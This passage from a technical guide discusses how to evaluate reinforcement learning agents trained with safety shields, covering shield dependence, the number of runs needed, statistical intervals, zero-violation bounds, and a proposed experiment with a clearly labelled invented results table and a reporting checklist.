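| No shield or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Shield, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Shield, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Shield, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Shield, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The agent that performed best with the shield on was almost useless without it. If an engineer planned to keep the shield on, rejecting this agent for its dependence would sacrifice a little performance for the ability to operate without the shield, which the drone would never need. At a weight of 10, removing the shield no longer changed the average return, but the drone still left the permitted area, so an unchanged return doesn't prove that an agent is safe without the shield.

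The first row shows the opposite problem, an agent that hadn't learned to work with a shield. The shield repeatedly stopped it from leaving the permitted area, which lowered its return and made its movements jerky. On a real drone, training with the shield and a penalty weight of 1 raised the return from 264 to 316. An agent trained without the shield but with a penalty for violations reached 312, so most of the improvement didn't require shielded training.

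*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to compete with each other, also treats using the same safety filter in training and deployment as essential, so that a robot can learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* lends some support to this by proving that a perfect shield doesn't reduce the return a safe agent can eventually reach. In principle, an agent that will always have such a shield loses nothing by learning with it.

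### When a test without the shield is useful

Even a permanent shield can fail, because a sensor may give a wrong reading or the shield may take too long to decide. Könighofer and colleagues can't guarantee a maximum calculation time for their shield, so they recommend it only where the agent can wait for an answer. A useful test of such a failure would switch the shield off partway through an episode, from a situation the shielded agent normally reaches. Switching it off at the start would test something else, because the agent might soon reach situations it never meets in service.

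A test without the shield can also show how much protection would remain if the task changed. Ferlez and colleagues moved the pedestrians by random distances, typically a metre or two. With the shield off, the collision rate rose from 8.5% to 34% for the agent trained without it and from 44% to 60% for the agent trained with it. With the shield on, neither agent hit anyone, because the shield uses the obstacle's measured position and its rule still applied. That rule assumes that obstacles stay still, so it might have failed if the pedestrians had started walking, and the agent's own ability to avoid collisions would then have mattered more.

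Finally, the designer may want to remove the shield to simplify the finished system or reduce its computation. Carr and colleagues note that an agent without a shield can be easier to verify, and that an over-cautious shield may be worth removing if some violations are merely inconvenient. In the drone simulation of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, training with the shield took about 10 milliseconds longer per step, and the drone had only 20 milliseconds between decisions, so a small on-board computer might not keep up.

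Yang and colleagues removed the shield from a humanoid robot for similar reasons. The robot has limited computing power, and its noisy sensors make the shield's calculations unreliable. After training in simulation with both a shield and a penalty, the real robot avoided obstacles and climbed steps 30 centimetres high without a shield, while a robot trained with neither stumbled on the steps. In their simpler navigation task, removing the shield from an agent trained the same way raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a collision would be.

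## How many runs are needed, and what should be reported?

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference between the shielded and unshielded agents and on how much results vary between runs of the same agent. Five runs of each agent may be enough to detect a large difference, but detecting a small one can take 40 or more. Showing that training rarely produces an unsafe agent also takes dozens of runs, no matter how many test episodes each agent completes.

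### Why runs differ

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same task can produce very different agents. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) traces this to two sources. Neural networks usually start with random weights, so agents differ before training begins. They then take different actions and encounter different random events, which affects what they learn next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) adds that calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly, so a run may not be reproducible even with a fixed random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator).

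On some tasks, runs fall into two separate groups. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) used a language model to design learning algorithms and tested one of these algorithms on the task where an underpowered car must climb a hill. Each run either solved the task, with a return of about −130, or failed with exactly −200. The average was −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten, because two of the three runs failed but only two of the ten did. If one run in five fails, a set of three will contain two or more failures about 10% of the time.

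Hamilton and colleagues criticise safe reinforcement learning studies that show a single run, because researchers can pick one that makes their method look good. They call for at least five runs and used ten themselves.

### What 20 runs of each agent revealed

Tomilin and colleagues trained eight agents 20 times each on the easiest version of all eight CRAX tasks. They then used 95% confidence intervals to calculate how precisely different numbers of runs would have measured the final reward and cost. If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true average.

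On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With five runs, an agent with an average reward of 100 would have a typical interval of 78 to 122. If a second agent had an equally wide interval, the interval for the difference between them would be about ±31, so a lead of 20 could easily be due to chance.

A standard formula explains why the first few runs help so much. If $\bar x$ is the average of $n$ runs and $s$ is their standard deviation, the interval is

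$$\bar x\pm t_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The multiplier $t_n$ accounts for the uncertainty in estimating $s$ from a few runs. It is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten, so $t_n/\sqrt n$ falls from 9.0 to 2.5, then 1.2, then 0.7.

The number of runs needed also depends on the task. With ten runs, the interval was about ±5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about ±30% on Point Push and two of the walking tasks. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 runs, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

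On Point Push and the robot-arm task, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to agree. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Haroon and colleagues, for example, used three runs to compare waiting times, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also used three.

### How many runs does it take to detect a difference?

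Suppose runs of each agent have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the true difference between the agents is $\delta$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test, researchers need roughly

$$n\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each agent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training existing models further with reinforcement learning, gives examples for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A difference of 5 points takes 16 runs of each agent, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

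The standard deviation has to come from separate training runs. Testing one trained agent many times measures that agent more precisely but doesn't show how much another run would differ. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured the two kinds of variation separately in *Memory or a Clock?* by training two unshielded agents on a gridworld, 30 times each, and testing every trained agent repeatedly. On that task, detecting a 10-point difference in success rate would take 11 runs of each agent, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 43. Averaging three tests of each trained agent would only reduce the 43 to 36, because most of the variation was between runs.

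The result was different for a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent had learned the task, defined as a success rate of at least 75% in two tests in a row. Repeating the tests changed the verdict for 8 of one agent's 30 runs. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learned the task would take 93 runs of each agent. The number of steps to a target return may also be unreliable, because it too depends on when a noisy curve crosses a threshold.

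*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes how to reduce the number of runs needed by training both agents from the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed. This helps if seeds that produce good results for one agent tend to do so for the other. But a shield changes the agent's actions, so the two agents' experiences may soon have little in common. Even without a shield, pairing hardly helped in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment. Judging by the two agents' standard deviations, 45 unpaired runs of each would have given as precise a comparison as the 43 pairs. Using the same seeds takes no extra effort, but researchers shouldn't count on needing fewer runs.

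### Tuning can change the ranking

If one agent has better settings, more runs won't make the comparison fair. On the easiest Push task, Tomilin and colleagues varied PPO's *clip*, which limits how much an update can change the policy. The table shows the average reward over three runs.

| Agent | Clip 0.3 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |
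| FOCOPS | 50.3 | Doesn't use this setting |

FOCOPS was ahead of the other three agents at the original setting and behind them at the new one. Three runs are few, especially on a task where three runs had agreed by chance, but luck is unlikely to explain a rise of about 50 points in all three of the others. Tuning FOCOPS's own settings and training it for longer raised its reward to 71.2, so poor settings may also explain some of its deficit.

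The costs stayed within about one unit of the limit of 25. A researcher who changed the clip only for the shielded agent could therefore report a large gain in reward at the same level of safety, even if the shield did nothing.

Giving every agent the same number of tuning trials avoids this, but the winning trial's score will still be too high on average. If a researcher tries four equally good settings with three runs each, the best of the four averages will exceed the true value by about 0.6 times the standard deviation of a single run, just by chance. When *RLDISCOVER* retested algorithms it had selected for their high scores, the new scores were lower on seven of nine tasks.

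The remedy is to choose settings with one set of seeds and measure the results with another. Reveron-Fonseca used three seeds for tuning, fixed the rule for choosing a setting in advance, and excluded those seeds from the results.

### Averages that hide unsafe runs

The $t$ formula assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve. A *bootstrap* interval avoids this assumption by using the observed runs to imitate repeated experiments:

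1. Draw $n$ results at random from the $n$ runs, allowing the same run to appear more than once.
2. Calculate their average.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the averages. The rest span the 95% interval.

Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default, but it can't account for behaviour that doesn't appear in the runs. They trained a DQN agent on a task where each run had about a 5% chance of being very poor. Ten runs will include no very poor run about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and the bootstrap interval will then be too narrow and too high. In this case, about 20 runs were enough to reflect the variation, and about 30 were enough to estimate the average accurately.

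Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs. They recommend drawing runs separately within each of several tasks and then combining the tasks. With ten runs per task, this gave good intervals for the combined score.

To summarise many tasks, they recommend the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This stops a few extreme scores from dominating the average, but in a safety comparison those scores may be the most important. Suppose seven of eight shielded agents have a violation rate of 0% and the eighth has a rate of 40%. The ordinary mean is 5%, while the interquartile mean is 0%. The interquartile mean would also hide a failure that Patterson and colleagues observed, in which a few of their DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode.

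A confidence interval describes the average agent, but an engineer usually deploys only one. A *tolerance interval* estimates the range that contains a chosen share of agents, such as 90%. As the number of runs grows, a confidence interval shrinks towards zero width, while a tolerance interval approaches the actual spread between agents. With 20 runs or fewer, the simplest solution is to plot each run as a dot.

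### What can zero violations prove?

If each episode has probability $p$ of a violation, then $n$ independent episodes are all safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the approximation $3/n$ to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation works well above about 30 trials, and the exact formula works for any number.

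| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives the same bound when there are no violations and also works when there are some. For example, one violation in 100 episodes gives an upper bound of 4.7% at 95% confidence. *CORE-RL* accepts 90% confidence, which requires 45 episodes without a violation to bound the failure rate at 5%, instead of the 59 required at 95% confidence.

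*ProbTest* (2025), a tool for testing programs that behave randomly, ran trained agents for 299 or 2,995 episodes. That many are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation if the true rate is 1% or 0.1%, respectively.

The calculation requires each episode to have its own starting state and chance events. Steps within an episode depend on one another, so 1,000 safe steps in one episode don't count as 1,000 independent trials.

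Estimating how often training produces an unsafe agent requires many runs, not just many test episodes. Suppose ten trained agents each complete 1,000 test episodes without a violation. The 10,000 clean episodes bound the average violation rate of those ten agents at about 0.03%. But an eleventh run might produce a very different agent, and only ten runs are available to estimate how often that happens. Up to 26% of future runs could produce an agent that fails the same test, and testing the original ten for a million more episodes wouldn't change this figure.

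*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same point about successes. With none in eight runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%, and 200 test questions don't replace 200 runs. The 37% comes from a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly higher upper limit than a one-sided interval. With none in 50 runs, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) calculates an upper limit of 7.1%.

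The rule of $3/n$ can mislead when only one of two agents has no violations. Suppose a shielded agent has none in 100 episodes and an unshielded agent has two. Comparing the shielded agent's upper bound of 3% with the unshielded agent's observed rate of 2% makes the shielded agent look worse, although it had fewer violations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way.

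Testing the difference in violation rates directly is better. If both agents were equally safe, the unshielded agent would commit both violations about a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the shield improves safety. With six violations and equally safe agents, all six would come from the unshielded agent only about 1.4% of the time.

If a shield has an absolute guarantee and its model is correct, the proof covers every possible episode and so supports a stronger claim than any of these tests. Testing then mainly checks the model and the software.

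### The published results on the slippery cliff

The lava task in MiniGridSafe, which Pranger and Könighofer call the slippery cliff, is small enough for a thorough comparison. In the experiment described earlier, agents trained with either of two shields rarely touched lava, while the unshielded agent kept touching it. The plots show the average of five runs, with the standard deviation shaded.

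On MiniGridSafe's patrol task, with a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid capture. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and it kept being captured.

Pranger and Könighofer compare shielded and unshielded learning using curves and descriptions, but they don't give final violation rates. The shading on the curves shows how much the runs varied, but not how precisely five runs measured the average. Even if all five runs with one of the shields had produced a perfectly safe agent, up to 45% of future runs might not.

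It's also unclear whether the unshielded agent failed to learn about the lava or learned to take the risk because doing so raises its expected reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal ten steps sooner raises its value by about 10%. A 4% chance of lava lowers the expected reward by about 0.08 points, because the agent misses the 1 point for the goal and also receives a 1-point penalty. A risky shortcut could therefore be the best policy under these rewards, in which case more training wouldn't make the agent safer. Testing an agent with a larger penalty would help settle this.

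### A more informative comparison

The following design uses the same task but allows firmer conclusions:

1. *Set one safety requirement.* After training, an agent may touch lava in at most 1% of episodes. Touching lava ends the episode and costs 1, so a limit of 0.01 on average cost is equivalent. Choose a shield threshold that keeps the risk over a whole episode below 1%.
2. *Choose the opponents.* Keep the published unshielded agent as a baseline. Add a penalised agent that loses points for every move the shield would block, and a constrained agent with a cost limit of 0.01. Show the risk of each move to these two agents and the shielded agent. All four use PPO, with the same starting tiles and time limit.
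3. *Tune every agent equally.* Try 12 combinations of settings per agent, with three runs each, including the shield's threshold and the size of the penalty. Select the combination with the highest success rate among those that meet the 1% limit. For the baseline, which has no limit, select the highest success rate.
4. *Fix the measures in advance.* Record the share of test episodes that reach the goal, the share that end in lava, the lava touches during training, and the steps needed to reach 80% success. The success rate is easier to compare than return because the agents have different penalties.
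5. *Choose the number of runs.* Suppose the tuning runs suggest a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in success rate. Detecting a 5-point difference would take 16 runs of each agent, so 20 leaves some margin. Use new seeds and train every agent for 200,000 steps.
6. *Test with the shield on and off.* Each finished agent completes 1,000 episodes in each condition. An agent passes if it touches lava at most four times, because the 95% upper bound on its rate is then about 0.9%. Five touches would put the bound above 1%.

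This takes 144 tuning runs and 80 final ones, compared with 15 in the published experiment. That many runs is practical on a small grid, since Reveron-Fonseca trained and retested 60 gridworld agents on a laptop in about six and a half hours.

### Reading the results

**All the results in this table are invented.** Where a cell has two figures, the first is from tests with the shield off and the second is from tests with it on. The pass column is based on tests with the shield on for the shielded agent and off for the other agents.

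| Agent | Success rate | Episodes ending in lava | Runs that pass | Lava touches per training run | Steps to 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% / 82% | 6.0% / 0.1% | 0 of 20 | 4,100 | 70,000 |
| Penalised | 89% / 89% | 0.4% / 0.1% | 18 of 20 | 900 | 90,000 |
| Constrained | 86% / 85% | 0.8% / 0.1% | 2 of 20 | 1,600 | 130,000 |
| Shielded | 84% / 91% | 2.5% / 0.1% | 20 of 20 | 40 | 50,000 |

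With 20 runs per agent and a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate between two agents is about ±3.2 points.

The baseline reaches the goal in 90% of episodes but breaks the safety requirement in every run. Comparing it with the shielded agent alone would show that shielding cuts lava touches from 6.0% to 0.1% without lowering the success rate. The second figures in the baseline's row are for the same agent with a shield added after training. It is then as safe as the shielded agent, but its success rate drops to 82%, 9 points below the shielded agent's. Training with the shield therefore helps the agent reach the goal when the shield is active.

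The penalised agent's average lava rate of 0.4% is well within the limit, but two of its 20 runs are unsafe. The agent touches lava in about 3% of episodes in those two runs and about 0.1% in the other 18. An interquartile mean would have excluded both unsafe runs. Turning on the shield removes the problem without affecting the success rate. The penalised agent is then only 2 points behind the shielded agent, which could be due to chance.

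The constrained agents did better than their row suggests. They touched lava 160 times in 20,000 episodes, which puts the upper bound on their average rate at about 0.9%, so as a group they meet the limit. Few pass individually because an agent with a true rate of 0.8% will touch lava about eight times in 1,000 episodes, and an agent can touch lava at most four times and still pass. A failed test here means that the agent wasn't shown to be safe in 1,000 episodes. The constrained agents' success rate is a more definite weakness. It is 5 points lower than the shielded agents', with an interval of 1.8 to 8.2 points.

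All 20 shielded agents pass, although up to 14% of future runs might fail. Both failures were in penalised runs, but this would happen about 24% of the time if the two methods were equally reliable, so it doesn't establish that shielded training is more reliable. The shielded agent also depends on its shield, since it touches lava in 2.5% of episodes when the shield is removed.

The shielded agent's clearest advantage is in training, where it touches lava 40 times per run, compared with 900 for the penalised agent. If the training were done on a physical robot, that difference would probably be enough reason to choose the shielded agent. For a robot that learns in a simulator, an engineer could reasonably choose either the shielded agent or a penalised agent with a shield added after training. The shielded agent needs fewer training steps, but the table gives no interval for that difference.

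### A reporting checklist

A published comparison should include:

- the safety requirement, the period it covers, and whether it applies during training;
- what each agent knows about the task, and whether the shield's model matches the simulator exactly;
- how the shield corrects actions, and which action and reward the agent learns from;
- the number of tuning trials for each agent, the settings tried, and the rule for choosing between them;
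- the number of runs and the number of test episodes per run, as separate figures;
- the result of every run, including failures;
- the type of interval or shading, and an interval for the difference between the agents;
- violations during training and in testing, with an upper bound where the count is zero;
- results with the shield on and off, if anyone might remove it or it might fail;
- training steps, episodes and computing time, including the data and effort used to build the shield.
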